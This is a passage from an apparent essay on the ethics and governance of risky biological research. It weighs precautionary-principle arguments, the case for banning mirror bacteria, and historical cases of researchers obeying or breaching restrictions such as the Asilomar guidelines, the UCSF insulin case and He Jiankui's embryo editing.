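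The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in 1954, made such a mistake. They thought that one form of lithium in the device would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. It contributed so much that the yield was about two and a half times what they expected, and fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

The weak point in the formula is the probability of disaster if the safety argument is unsound. Refuting a safety argument does not show that the activity is dangerous. A flaw in a proof that baking bread cannot end the world would give bakers no reason to stop, because there was never any reason to think baking could do so. That probability has to be estimated from other knowledge, such as how similar pathogens behave, and experts may disagree about that as much as they did about the original risk.

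The formula also does not rule out every experiment with a conceivable danger. If an escape would kill 10 million people and has a one in 10 million chance of happening each year, the expected toll is one death a year, and plenty of research is worth that. But the formula does undermine extreme confidence that an experiment is safe. Suppose Fouchier's calculation has a 1 in 100 chance of missing something important, in which case the lowest pandemic risk from Lipsitch and Inglesby would be correct. The yearly risk is then about one in a million, and the expected toll is between 20 and 1,600 deaths a year instead of practically none.

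### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle appeals to people who do not trust such numbers enough to act on them. Governments adopted a weak form of it in the Rio Declaration at a United Nations conference in 1992. They agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) calls weak versions unobjectionable truisms, but still thinks they are useful against companies that demand unambiguous proof of harm before they accept any regulation.

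Under the weak principle, a virologist could not defeat a proposed restriction on a risky experiment just by pointing out that nobody has proved the altered virus would spread among people. But officials would still have to decide whether the restriction's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, and the principle gives them no way to do so. Sunstein suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence, so that weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence a regulation.

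A stronger version of the precautionary principle came in 1998, when a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and declared that the proponent of a potentially harmful activity, not the public, should bear the burden of proof. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that this can mean providing evidence up to some agreed standard rather than absolute proof of safety, which no researcher could provide. The requirement has the practical advantage of giving laboratories a motive to investigate dangers they might prefer to ignore if they could carry on until someone else demonstrated harm.

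The protection gained by shifting the burden of proof depends on the standard researchers must meet. Fouchier would have said that his calculation met any reasonable standard, and his critics would have said that it met none. Shifting the burden decides who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is with new pathogens.

Another strong version, called maximin, chooses the option with the best worst outcome and needs no probabilities. If one policy could have an outcome worth 7 or 6, and another an outcome worth 15 or 5, maximin selects the first because 6 is better than 5. That seems much too cautious if the numbers measure something people care about and an outcome of 5 is tolerable. The rule is more attractive when the bad outcome is a pandemic.

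The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2004) therefore limits maximin to cases that meet three conditions, which he takes from John Rawls's work on justice. The people deciding must lack reliable information about the probabilities, care little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and face outcomes they cannot accept. In a fuller statement in 2006, he added that the threats must be realistic, so an invented catastrophe is not enough to stop an experiment. He calls this the core of the precautionary principle and thinks it avoids the usual objection that precaution is extreme or irrational.

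Gardiner's test does little to settle the bird flu dispute, because it gives a clear answer only to someone who already thinks the benefits of the research are small. A pandemic is plainly unacceptable, and the probabilities are unreliable, although Fouchier would deny that they are. But supporters of the research care a great deal about what they might learn, since they hope it will prevent a natural pandemic.

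Sunstein sees this as a general weakness, as does the philosopher Daniel Steel in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. If a precaution is certain to prevent a catastrophe and requires almost no sacrifice, every sensible rule recommends it, so the principle adds little. Real disputes do involve sacrifices. Gardiner argued that climate change met his conditions partly because stabilising emissions would cost "only" about 2% of world production. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, finds it implausible that governments could care so little about losses on that scale. When there are no reliable probabilities, he proposes asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what exactly people would lose by avoiding it. Officials can often answer both questions, at least roughly.

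He also points out that they are rarely completely ignorant of the probabilities. They can often say that a risk lies between two figures, but not where, which he calls bounded uncertainty. The Lipsitch–Inglesby estimate is an example. By that estimate, an experiment that saves fewer than 2,000 lives per laboratory-year should stop, one that saves more than 1.6 million should continue, and the cases in between are open to dispute.

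Philosophers also disagree about whether maximin is the right way to express caution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dying lake that a chemical might save, at some cost to the animals that drink from it. Scientists disagree about whether the chemical will work, the lake will recover on its own, or it will die regardless. Under maximin, the lake should be left alone, because the worst outcome is a dead lake and harmed animals. Under another cautious rule, minimax regret, the right choice is the one whose largest possible shortfall from the best available result is smallest, which here means adding the chemical. Both rules are recognisably precautionary. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, argues that no single decision rule can capture precaution.

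### The ban has a worst case too

Sunstein objects mainly to strong precaution as a general rule, which he thinks "leads in no direction at all" because every option has dangers, including doing nothing. If officials must prevent any possible serious harm, they must stop an experiment that could release a virus. But the same rule forbids stopping it, because people could die without a vaccine that the experiment might have led to. The rule would also forbid a compromise, such as allowing the work only in a few laboratories, since that carries some of both risks.

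Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear advice because people apply it to the dangers they happen to notice. They mind losing what they have more than missing an equal gain, so they worry more about a laboratory outbreak than about a cure that is never found. Many also assume that nature is safer than technology, and vivid disasters come to mind more easily than dull ones. Countries are selective too. He observes that Europe has been more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef but less cautious about mad cow disease.

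In 1978 Stich had made a similar argument against opponents of recombinant DNA research. They reasoned that even a supposedly safe experiment might produce bacteria that destroyed society, and that any chance of this, however small, was too much. Stich accepted that the chance was not zero, but argued that the same principle would forbid almost all scientific research. The next compound a chemist makes could in theory be an uncontainable carcinogen, and an experiment in plant breeding could produce a weed that ruins the world's grain harvest. The principle would also rule out banning recombinant DNA research, because the climate might one day change so quickly that only genetic engineering could adapt crops in time to prevent a famine.

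Stich compared the argument to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to become a Christian. But a god who damns only Christians is also possible, so the wager gives no guidance. Similarly, catastrophe is possible whether an experiment is stopped or allowed, so the mere possibility can't settle which to do.

He took more seriously the more moderate principle that an activity should not continue unless people know "with considerable assurance" that a disaster is very unlikely. Because this principle depends on evidence about probability, it does not forbid everything, but he found it odd that it ignored benefits. His own method was to break the disaster into steps. For a recombinant bacterium to cause an epidemic, scientists would have to make one that caused disease, and it would then have to escape, survive in nature and compete with microbes already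 adapted by natural selection. Scientists can measure some of these probabilities, such as the chance that a weakened strain survives outside the laboratory. For the others, he proposed using the highest estimate that a responsible expert would give. If the research is still worthwhile at these high estimates, it is worthwhile at lower ones. The method works only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened, because a bacterium hardy enough to survive outside may also be unusually good at competing there.

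Steel replies to Sunstein that a sensible precautionary principle has to pass its own test. Each version of the principle specifies three things: how serious the harm is, how strong the evidence for it must be, and what precaution follows. Two requirements limit which versions officials may use. What he calls consistency requires that the version that recommends a precaution not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires officials to choose the cheapest of the precautions that pass. A further rule, which he considers the most basic, is that uncertainty must not become a reason for inaction.

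One version of the precautionary principle bans any experiment that could possibly cause a catastrophe. It fails the consistency test because a ban could possibly cause a catastrophe too, as Stich's famine shows. Another version bans an experiment if scientists can describe a plausible mechanism by which it would cause a catastrophe, unless they can make it safe. This version may pass, provided nobody can describe an equally plausible mechanism by which the ban would cause one. Once officials have decided what harm they want to prevent, Steel would have them use the least demanding standard of evidence that still gives a consistent answer, so that the principle stays cautious without forbidding everything.

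He argues that requiring a minimum level of evidence does not solve the problem by itself, because the evidence for the precaution's own dangers may also reach that level. Nor, in his view, can a government excuse the harm done by a regulation by saying that the duty not to injure people is stronger than the duty to help them, since imposing a regulation is also an act. That argument may work better for funding, because an agency that declines to pay for an experiment is arguably just not helping.

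Steel's reply shows that strong precaution need not contradict itself, but the principle can still be hard to apply. Supporters of the ferret experiments could argue that a ban might also contribute to a catastrophe, because health agencies could miss a natural strain that was adapting to mammals. Judging whether that is as plausible as an escape from a laboratory requires knowledge of virology and surveillance, which a consistent principle does not provide.

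### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make. Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Known organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins and pieces of DNA, but a living cell needs thousands of parts working together. The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would take a large investment.

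The synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, who had herself worked towards a mirror cell, and her co-authors warned that such a bacterium might cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. The immune system recognises many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, and mirror molecules would have the wrong shapes. Our enzymes would also struggle to cut up mirror proteins, a step in producing many immune responses. The same mismatch could protect the bacterium outdoors, because the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not reproduce in it and predators might be unable to digest it. It could not use much of the food that ordinary bacteria eat, but it could live on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form, such as glycerol. A long technical report accompanied the article. The group recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria, and that funders not pay for such work,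 unless compelling evidence showed that the bacteria would not be dangerous. It did not want to stop research on mirror molecules in general.

This argument is much better than the one Stich ridiculed, because it describes a mechanism and explains why the usual obstacles might fail. The last step in his chain of events was unlikely, since a weakened laboratory microbe would probably lose to its wild competitors. The fear about mirror bacteria is that many of their natural enemies would be unable to attack them. But nobody has measured how well a mirror bacterium would grow in a person or in soil, and any estimate of the probability that one would cause a catastrophe is a judgement based on what biologists know about ordinary cells.

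The case for stopping is unusually strong because creating a mirror bacterium would bring so little benefit. Mirror molecules could make useful drugs, since the body breaks them down slowly, and a mirror bacterium might one day manufacture them cheaply. But chemists can make many of them without a living cell. Suppose that creating the organism had only a one in a million chance of leading to the deaths of a billion people. The expected loss would be 1,000 lives, and it is not obvious that cheaper manufacturing would save as many. Someone who puts the chance at one in a billion gets an expected loss of one life, and would need a reason besides expected deaths to stop the work. The experiment also fits Gardiner's conditions, because the probabilities are unreliable, the worst case is unacceptable and at least arguably realistic, and people would give up little by avoiding it.

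A ban on creating the organism also seems to pass Steel's consistency test. Scientists can study defences using mirror molecules and ordinary immune cells, without creating a mirror bacterium. This addresses the best argument that a ban could itself lead to disaster, which is that a hostile government might build one while everyone else was unprepared.

Another argument for stopping early is that researchers would give up little now, since no company sells mirror bacteria and few careers depend on them. Once several laboratories are close to making them, each will have money and reputation at stake, and one that is more optimistic than the rest could go ahead. If a self-replicating organism established itself in the environment, it might be impossible to remove.

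Some scientists think a ban on mirror bacteria would be premature. The biochemist Andrew Ellington compared it to banning the transistor because of worries about cybercrime decades later. He has a point, because people know least about a technology's benefits when it is easiest to stop. But the transistor's harms developed gradually, which left time to respond, whereas the fear about mirror bacteria is that the first serious mistake could be irreversible.

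Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in Hangzhou, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a living mirror cell is far beyond current abilities, and that alarm about it could hold back useful molecular research. Other sceptics doubt that a mirror bacterium would find enough food to flourish, or that the immune system would be as ineffective against it as the warning suggests. These objections lower the estimated probability of disaster, but none of them gives a reason to build the organism.

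Sunstein gives a more general reason to be wary of precaution. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops were a good case for his principle, and the philosopher Jon Elster thought the same of nuclear power. Sunstein says that both examples now look "badly out of date". Mirror life may also look like an outdated example in twenty years. But poor farmers and electricity users stood to lose a lot from the earlier precautions, and it is hard to name anyone who would lose as much if no one made a mirror bacterium.

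By 2026 the ban had gained official support. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee had recommended a precautionary global moratorium in 2025, and the US government had ruled out funding for mirror organisms. Few scientists openly argue for making a mirror bacterium, and the dispute is now about how early in the research to stop. The hardest case is a mirror ribosome, a molecular machine that would assemble mirror proteins. Drug researchers want one because it could make long mirror proteins far more cheaply than chemists can, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell. A ribosome in a test tube cannot infect anyone, so a ban would sacrifice real benefits to prevent a danger that still depends on many later steps, though having the ribosome would make those steps easier for everybody.

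Wherever governments draw the line, research bans should be explicit, precise and open to debate, as Douglas told New Humanist. As a bad example, she cited Congress's 1996 instruction to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention not to spend money on promoting gun control. The agency took this as a ban on all research into gun violence until Congress clarified the law in 2018. A vague rule against "mirror biology" could similarly frighten chemists away from harmless molecules, which would make it much harder to argue that the precaution sacrifices almost no useful research.

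## Do researchers obey rules against risky experiments?

A ban on mirror bacteria would protect people only if researchers obeyed it. As far as anyone can tell, most scientists have followed earlier restrictions on risky work, including some with no legal force. But a few have misread the rules, hidden what they were doing or denied that a rule applied to them.

### The pause of 1974

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, told a summer course about her next experiment. She planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. One of the instructors, Robert Pollack, was alarmed and phoned Berg to urge him to stop. Berg saw no real danger at first, according to Yi (2025) in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. But Mertz told him she would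 not go on with the experiment, and he called it off in early 1972, although there was no rule against it.

Other laboratories were soon joining DNA from different species, and in April 1974 Berg and a few colleagues met for a day to decide what to do. Some wanted to halt a wide range of experiments, while others felt that even suggesting a halt infringed scientists' right to design their own research (Peterson, 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). That July, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists throughout the world to defer only two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself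 inside bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted they were acting on potential rather than demonstrated risks, and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile work. They asked only for careful thought about a much larger group of experiments, which put other animal DNA into bacteria.

The pause lasted about seven months. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it "universally observed". The physician and policy scholar Robert Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission, says only that no violations are known. His wording is safer, because nobody inspected laboratories to check. The Soviet Union was also building a secret biological weapons programme in those years and was unlikely to have disclosed a breach.

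Still, there are good reasons to think the pause held among scientists who worked openly. It was brief and covered few experiments. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the technique and were giving up more than most. Other people also made it harder to cheat. Peterson recounts that one company that sold the enzymes for cutting DNA enclosed a printed notice telling customers not to use them for the deferred experiments. In Britain, where smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people, the Medical Research Council in effect banned the experiments, so the pause there was not entirely voluntary.

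### Asilomar and the 1976 guidelines

In February 1975, 133 molecular biologists, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause. Some scientists hesitated to call any experiment hazardous because they feared the moratorium on it would become permanent. Others worried that governments would ban the whole field if scientists seemed careless. Berg later recalled that the debate turned when someone suggested ranking experiments by risk and applying stricter precautions to the riskier ones, so that nobody had to vote for or against recombinant DNA as a whole.

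The conference agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should resume. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) said that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible and be stricter at the beginning. Researchers could reduce the danger by working in sealed laboratories and using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments were too dangerous for any existing laboratory, including those with DNA from highly pathogenic organisms or with genes for toxins.

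An NIH committee adopted the draft statement as interim rules on the day the conference ended, and the NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. These set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. At the middle biological level, only about one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines bound researchers who took NIH money, who made up most of the field, and companies followed them voluntarily. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research, but none passed.

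The NIH could amend the guidelines as evidence came in, and it soon relaxed them. In his memoir, Donald Fredrickson, then the agency's director, dates their revision to 1976–78 and their "winding down" to 1979–81. Scientists had found that organisms exchange genes in nature, tests suggested that the weakened bacteria were safe, and no accident had occurred. Researchers had also begun to copy useful genes, such as those for insulin and growth hormone, which drew attention to the benefits.

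The rules changed with the evidence, so researchers did not have to obey strict ones for long after they stopped believing in the danger. Cook-Deegan thinks more burdensome or scientifically dubious guidelines would have led to more breaches. Nobody can test that, but it fits the case that embarrassed the NIH most, in which a rule delayed scientists who were racing rivals and thought their method was safe.

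### The insulin race

The guidelines allowed researchers to put mammalian genes into bacteria only by using a plasmid that the NIH director had certified. A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that can carry a gene into a bacterium, which then copies it. Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had designed a particularly good plasmid called pBR322. In mid-January 1977 the NIH committee approved pBR322 provisionally, but wanted more safety data before the director certified it.

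Boyer heard about the approval at a conference in Miami and phoned his laboratory, where a colleague told Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months. Ullrich began using pBR322 to copy the rat insulin gene, which a Harvard group and others were also trying to copy. He later said he had not known that approval and certification were different. That is believable, since another UCSF researcher made the same mistake, and the NIH office in charge was so short of staff that it often announced even formal decisions by phone.

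But the mistake does not explain why the group kept working with the gene copies after 4 February, when it learned at a meeting that the plasmid was not certified. Its members made no new copies but went on growing and analysing existing ones until at least 3 March. The university's biosafety committee found "no satisfactory explanation" for this. In mid-March William Rutter, one of the two project leaders, phoned a deputy director of the NIH. They decided against a formal report, and Rutter later testified that he had meant to pass on the information without creating "a need to disclose". Ullrich said he destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. The group repeated the work with a plasmid certified in April and announced its success in May, without mentioning the first attempt.

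The magazine *Science* exposed the breach in September. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that the researchers claimed to have destroyed the material as soon as they realised their error, and that other scientists were asking how the group had finished so quickly. The university patented the work and later sued the drug company Eli Lilly, whose lawyers obtained the laboratory notebooks. Eighteen years after the *Science* report, a federal judge found that the researchers had knowingly gone on using the plasmid or its products, that they had kept the purified DNA, and that the data they published came from the forbidden experiment. In his notes of a March 1977 call to the biotechnology company Genentech, Howard Goodman, the other project leader, wrote: "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet."

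Cook-Deegan, who reprints much of the judgment, still counts the case as an inadvertent breach. That is a fair description of what happened in January, but the evidence shows that the group then chose to carry on and conceal the breach. The penalties were light. Investigations at UCSF and the NIH ended without further action, though Rutter and Boyer had to explain themselves at a Senate hearing. The judge ruled in 1995 that the patent was unenforceable because the university had deceived the patent office. An appeals court overturned that ruling in 1997, but the university lost the patent claims for a different reason.

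The breach put nobody in danger. Tests later showed that pBR322 was safer than the plasmid the group switched to in order to follow the rule. But the researchers did not have those results when they decided to continue.

Soon afterwards Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School came under suspicion because the NIH had no signed agreement on file for his recombinant DNA work. He had helped to write the guidelines, but he thought the rules were pointless and openly called the dangers "imaginary". Investigators found that he had misled Harvard's biosafety committee to hurry it along, but that his laboratory had followed the safety rules throughout. The NIH suspended his recombinant DNA grants for five months while it investigated, so he lost more funding than the UCSF group did.

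### Martin Cline

Martin Cline, a department chairman at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wanted to treat inherited blood disorders by putting a working gene into patients' bone marrow cells. Even for a trial abroad, he needed approval from a UCLA board that protected human subjects, and the recombinant DNA guidelines applied to his materials. He submitted his plan in May 1979. The board let him reject his direct competitors as reviewers and eventually consulted four outside experts, who all thought the trial was premature.

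In July 1980, while the board was still considering the plan, Cline treated a 21-year-old woman in Israel and a 16-year-old girl in Italy. The board turned him down the day after he finished. He used recombinant DNA after telling the patients and his collaborators that he would not.

Rumours reached W. French Anderson, an NIH scientist who also hoped to do gene therapy. When an NIH ethicist phoned Cline to ask about the experiments, Cline denied having done them. The *Los Angeles Times* broke the story in October. Cline said that he had acted in his patients' best interests. Cook-Deegan does not believe him, because Cline had not told the patients what he was giving them and had never tested the same procedure in animals. Doctors were also testing a more promising treatment at the time, and both patients later benefited from it.

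Cline resigned as chairman and lost several grants. For three years he had to attach the investigators' report to new applications for this kind of research or for NIH money. Cook-Deegan calls the punishment "swift and fair", since it damaged the reputation Cline had probably hoped to improve. The punishment was harsher than UCSF's, but Cline remained a scientist and did not go to prison.

### The trees on the roof

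Companies have broken rules too. In October 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a policy that nobody should test genetically engineered microbes outdoors without its approval. The next month Advanced Genetic Sciences, a firm in Oakland, California, told the agency that it wanted to field-test bacteria it had altered in the hope of protecting crops from frost. The agency replied in February 1985 that the company would need a permit, and granted one that November (EPA, 1985).

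The agency then learned that the company had injected the bacteria into trees early that year, before it had any permit. The trees stood on the roof of the company's headquarters, though officials had thought the tests were indoors. The company did not believe it had broken any rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Will Probe Test of Bacteria Created in Lab*. It argued that the bacteria were safely contained under the bark. The EPA answered that they could leak out with the sap and that insects could then carry them away.

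The EPA withdrew the permit and fined the company $20,000, its first fine for a test of engineered organisms. Synapse's *Genetic Releases Fuel Controversy* (1986) reported that the agency also ruled at the time that the company had deliberately falsified information in its applications. The company's chief executive dismissed the affair as "a minor incident that has been blown up". He was probably right about the physical danger, since the EPA still considered the planned field test safe while it was investigating. In April 1987 the company sprayed its bacteria on a strawberry patch with official monitors present, and no problems appeared. But when a company conceals a test, even a harmless one, regulators find it harder to trust its evidence about dangerous tests.

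Advanced Genetic Sciences never claimed a right to disobey, unlike Gary Strobel, a Montana plant pathologist who experimented without the EPA's approval in 1987 and called it civil disobedience.

### He Jiankui's edited babies

In 2015 a group of scientists tried to repeat what biologists had done in 1974 by publicly asking their colleagues not to use CRISPR, a new gene-editing tool, to change human embryos yet. CRISPR had made such changes much easier, and they would pass to later generations. A large international conference followed the request. *Trust in Science* points out how closely these events resembled the 1974 letter and Asilomar.

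He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, went ahead with a risky experiment despite the rules. In November 2018 journalists discovered that he had been trying to produce gene-edited babies, and he announced that twin girls had been born. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but fertility clinics already had a safe way to prevent fathers from passing on the virus.

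Chinese health regulations from 2003 forbade doctors to implant genetically altered embryos but did not make it a crime. He Jiankui told a conference in Hong Kong that he was proud of what he had done, and presented it as a way to help families affected by HIV. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally. The court found that he and two colleagues had sought fame and profit and had forged ethics documents, according to the state news agency Xinhua. His university had already dismissed him. China later amended its criminal law to cover such experiments explicitly.

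Several American scientists had known of his plans. Some told him the experiment was a mistake, but none made it public in time to stop him. Pollack's phone call had worked in 1971 because Mertz and Berg were willing to listen, but a colleague who objects in private has little power over someone determined to go ahead.

### Did a rule apply in Boston?

In October 2022, researchers at Boston University posted a paper about a hybrid coronavirus they had made by giving the original pandemic virus the spike protein of the Omicron variant. They wanted to know whether the spike explained why Omicron caused milder disease. The hybrid killed 80% of the laboratory mice infected with it, compared with all of those infected with the original virus and none of those infected with Omicron.

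Since 2017, US policy had required special review before the government funded work likely to make a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible or virulent. An official at the NIH's infectious disease institute told the news site STAT that the researchers had not mentioned this experiment in their grant applications or progress reports, and that the institute would have wanted to discuss it in advance. The university replied that it had paid for the experiment itself and that federal grants had only helped to develop tools the group used. It also said that its own biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had approved the work.

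The parties disagreed partly about whether a rule on funded research applies when a grant pays for a method and the university pays for the experiment. They also disagreed about which virus to compare the hybrid with. It was deadlier to mice than Omicron but less deadly than the original virus, so the university could say that the group had weakened a virus, while critics said that the group had strengthened one. The mice were also unusually vulnerable to the infection, so the 80% figure is weak evidence about the effect on people.

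He Jiankui's forged documents show that he knew he was evading a rule. The Boston group published its results under its own names and had local approval, so it seems more likely that the researchers thought they were complying. But scientists benefit from reading a rule narrowly, and they will often do so if they are allowed to settle doubtful cases themselves. A regulator can prevent this by specifying which strain is the baseline and requiring researchers to ask before they start.

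### Obeying by going elsewhere

Scientists can also obey a rule while defeating its purpose. The Harvard group that lost the race for the rat gene wanted to make bacteria produce human insulin. Its leader, Walter Gilbert, took the experiment to England because the regulations there were less strict, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked* (1978). The move was legal, but the experiment failed because a trace of rat DNA on the group's equipment had contaminated the human material.

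The head of Advanced Genetic Sciences likewise said that if his company could not continue in the United States, it would move to Europe or Latin America. Other firms changed their products. In *Testing The Future*, the science writer Yvonne Baskin (1987) found one that killed its engineered microbes before spraying them so it could test them outdoors without the usual delay, which was also good for safety. Others complied with the rule by altering microbes with chemicals or radiation, methods that were mostly unregulated but cruder and less predictable than genetic engineering.

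The US government's refusal to fund research on human embryos had a larger effect of this kind. Many scientists thought the ban was unwise, but Cook-Deegan found that they respected it almost without exception in federally funded work. Meanwhile, private clinics used patients' fees to develop in vitro fertilisation. Congress's technology assessment office concluded in 1988 that the government had given up its most direct way of influencing the field. The ban kept taxpayers' money out of embryo research but did little to limit the research itself.

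### Breaches nobody sees

Cook-Deegan counts two breaches of the recombinant DNA guidelines, but a breach becomes known only if someone discovers it and tells others. Nobody knows what share of breaches comes to light. If all of them did, there were two, but if only one in ten did, there were probably about twenty.

The famous cases are not a representative sample. The insulin, gene therapy and edited-baby cases all attracted rivals and reporters, who did more than inspectors to expose the breaches. A scientist who ignored a containment rule in a dull experiment would not have drawn that attention. People are also more likely to remember a breach that led to a scandal, which makes rule-breakers look more ambitious and deceitful than they may usually be.

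Anonymous surveys can find some of the missing cases. *Scientists behaving badly* (2005), by Brian Martinson, Melissa Anderson and Raymond de Vries, reported on a survey of NIH-funded scientists. It drew 3,247 usable replies, from 52% of the mid-career scientists reached and 43% of the early-career ones. Only 0.3%, about ten people, admitted to ignoring major requirements for protecting human subjects in the previous three years, but 7.6%, roughly 250, said they had got round minor ones. A third admitted at least one of ten serious kinds of misbehaviour, which ranged from falsifying data to using someone else's ideas without credit.

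Some scientists who broke rules probably did not reply or did not admit it, so the true figures may be higher. The scientists also decided for themselves what counted as minor. The survey supports the impression that flagrant breaches are rare and small ones common, at least in research on human subjects. Its published results do not include a rate for breaches of biosafety rules.

In a survey published in 2009, the National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) asked life scientists whether they had changed their behaviour because others might misuse their research, even where no rule required it. They wrote to 10,000 AAAS members, and fewer than a fifth replied. About 15% of those who replied, or 260 people, had made changes such as dropping or avoiding projects, turning down collaborators or being more guarded about their work.

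The 15% could be badly wrong, because so few scientists replied and those who worried about misuse had more reason to. If none of the others in the sample had limited their work, the share would be 2.6%. That would still mean hundreds of scientists across the field had limited themselves voluntarily. The survey cannot show whether they gave up the right projects, since a cautious scientist may abandon harmless work while a more confident colleague continues with something dangerous.

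Gowri Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2022) ran a larger survey of academics in all fields in the Netherlands and received 6,813 completed questionnaires, a response rate of 21%. About 4% of respondents said they had fabricated data in the previous three years, and about 4% said they had falsified data. Those rates are much higher than the 0.3% for falsification in the 2005 survey, perhaps because the Dutch survey used a technique that protected people who admitted misconduct. It did not cover dangerous experiments, but it suggests that direct questions may miss a good deal of serious misconduct.

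### Why researchers comply

Fear of punishment cannot be the main reason researchers obey, because the 1974 pause had no penalties and seems to have held. The psychologist Tom Tyler came to a similar conclusion about ordinary laws in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago and spoke to about half of them again a year later. Belief that the authorities were legitimate was a better predictor of obedience than fear of being caught, and people were more likely to see the police and courts as legitimate if they felt that these treated people fairly. Tyler asked about offences such as speeding and littering, so his results may not apply to a scientist with a career at stake.

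In a 2006 analysis of their survey, Martinson and his colleagues found something similar among scientists. Those who felt unfairly treated, either in their rewards or in how others made decisions about them, admitted more misbehaviour. Unfair treatment may lead people to break rules, but people who have broken rules may also call the system unfair to excuse themselves, and a single survey cannot separate the two. Scientists can also obey a rule without agreeing with it. Thomas thought that the hazards of recombinant DNA were imaginary, and embryo researchers disliked the funding ban.

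Self-interest explains much of this. Most recombinant DNA researchers depended on the NIH, which could withdraw their funding without going to court. They also shared an interest in avoiding scandal. Cook-Deegan thinks that scientists obeyed at first because they were worried about the hazard, and soon also because they saw that a breach could make the whole field lose the public's trust. That fear was reasonable in 1977, when bills were before Congress. But the same fear can lead a group that has already broken a rule to hide it, to protect the field as well as itself.

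Colleagues influence compliance most when they know what a researcher is doing. Mertz gave up her experiment after describing it to a class, and Anderson passed on the rumours about Cline. Competition tempted the UCSF group to use the best plasmid before anyone had certified it, but it also gave others a reason to expose the breach. Gilbert, who had lost the race, was the expert at the insulin patent trial who matched the published data to the forbidden experiment.

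The chance of being caught probably matters more than the size of the penalty. In the Dutch survey, researchers who expected reviewers to detect misconduct were less likely to report having committed it, as were those who believed more strongly in the norms of science. Cline and He Jiankui both risked their careers and seem to have expected that success would excuse them, so a heavier penalty might not have deterred them, though earlier discovery would have stopped them.

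Breaches caused by confusion are the easiest to prevent. Ullrich would not have started when he did if the NIH had made clear that an approved plasmid was still forbidden. Historians and ethicists disagree about how well the system worked. Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, conclude from the first NIH guidelines that scientists can regulate themselves. Yi sees little evidence in the commercial race for insulin that anyone was regulating the technology effectively. Both can be partly right, because most laboratories followed the guidelines, but one of the most competitive broke them and kept its result.

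Cook-Deegan concludes that moratoria "work well in general but may be violated by isolated individuals". How much these violations matter depends on the experiment. If one laboratory in a hundred ignores a rule about gloves, the rule still prevents most of the infections it was meant to. But if 300 laboratories could make a virus capable of starting a pandemic, and each had an independent 1% chance of defying a ban, the chance that at least one would make it would be about 95%.

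## Should limits be enforced by law or left to scientists?

The risk that one laboratory will defy a ban is a reason to back the ban with legal penalties, since a scientist who ignores colleagues may still fear losing a licence. But the people who write, apply and update the law can be mistaken or self-interested too.

### The case for self-governance

Under self-governance, scientists control research through their own norms, committees and journals, without legal penalties. Supporters say that scientists know the work best. Two experiments that look alike to an official may differ greatly in risk, and sometimes only a specialist will notice. Scientists can also revise a guideline soon after the evidence changes, whereas a law may stay in force for years after people stop believing in the danger.

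In 2004, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, preferred to rely on scientists' voluntary restraint rather than censorship. It accepted that there was a case for censoring some dangerous results, as Evans and colleagues recount, but thought censorship would hold back biology too much.

Voluntary restraint can work. Around 2014 researchers found what seemed to be a new form of botulinum toxin, the most lethal toxin known, and no antitoxin was known to work against it. They agreed to withhold its genetic sequence, and published it in June 2015 after an existing antitoxin turned out to neutralise it. This was an easy case, though, because they were only delaying publication, and a scientist who gives up an experiment altogether loses much more.

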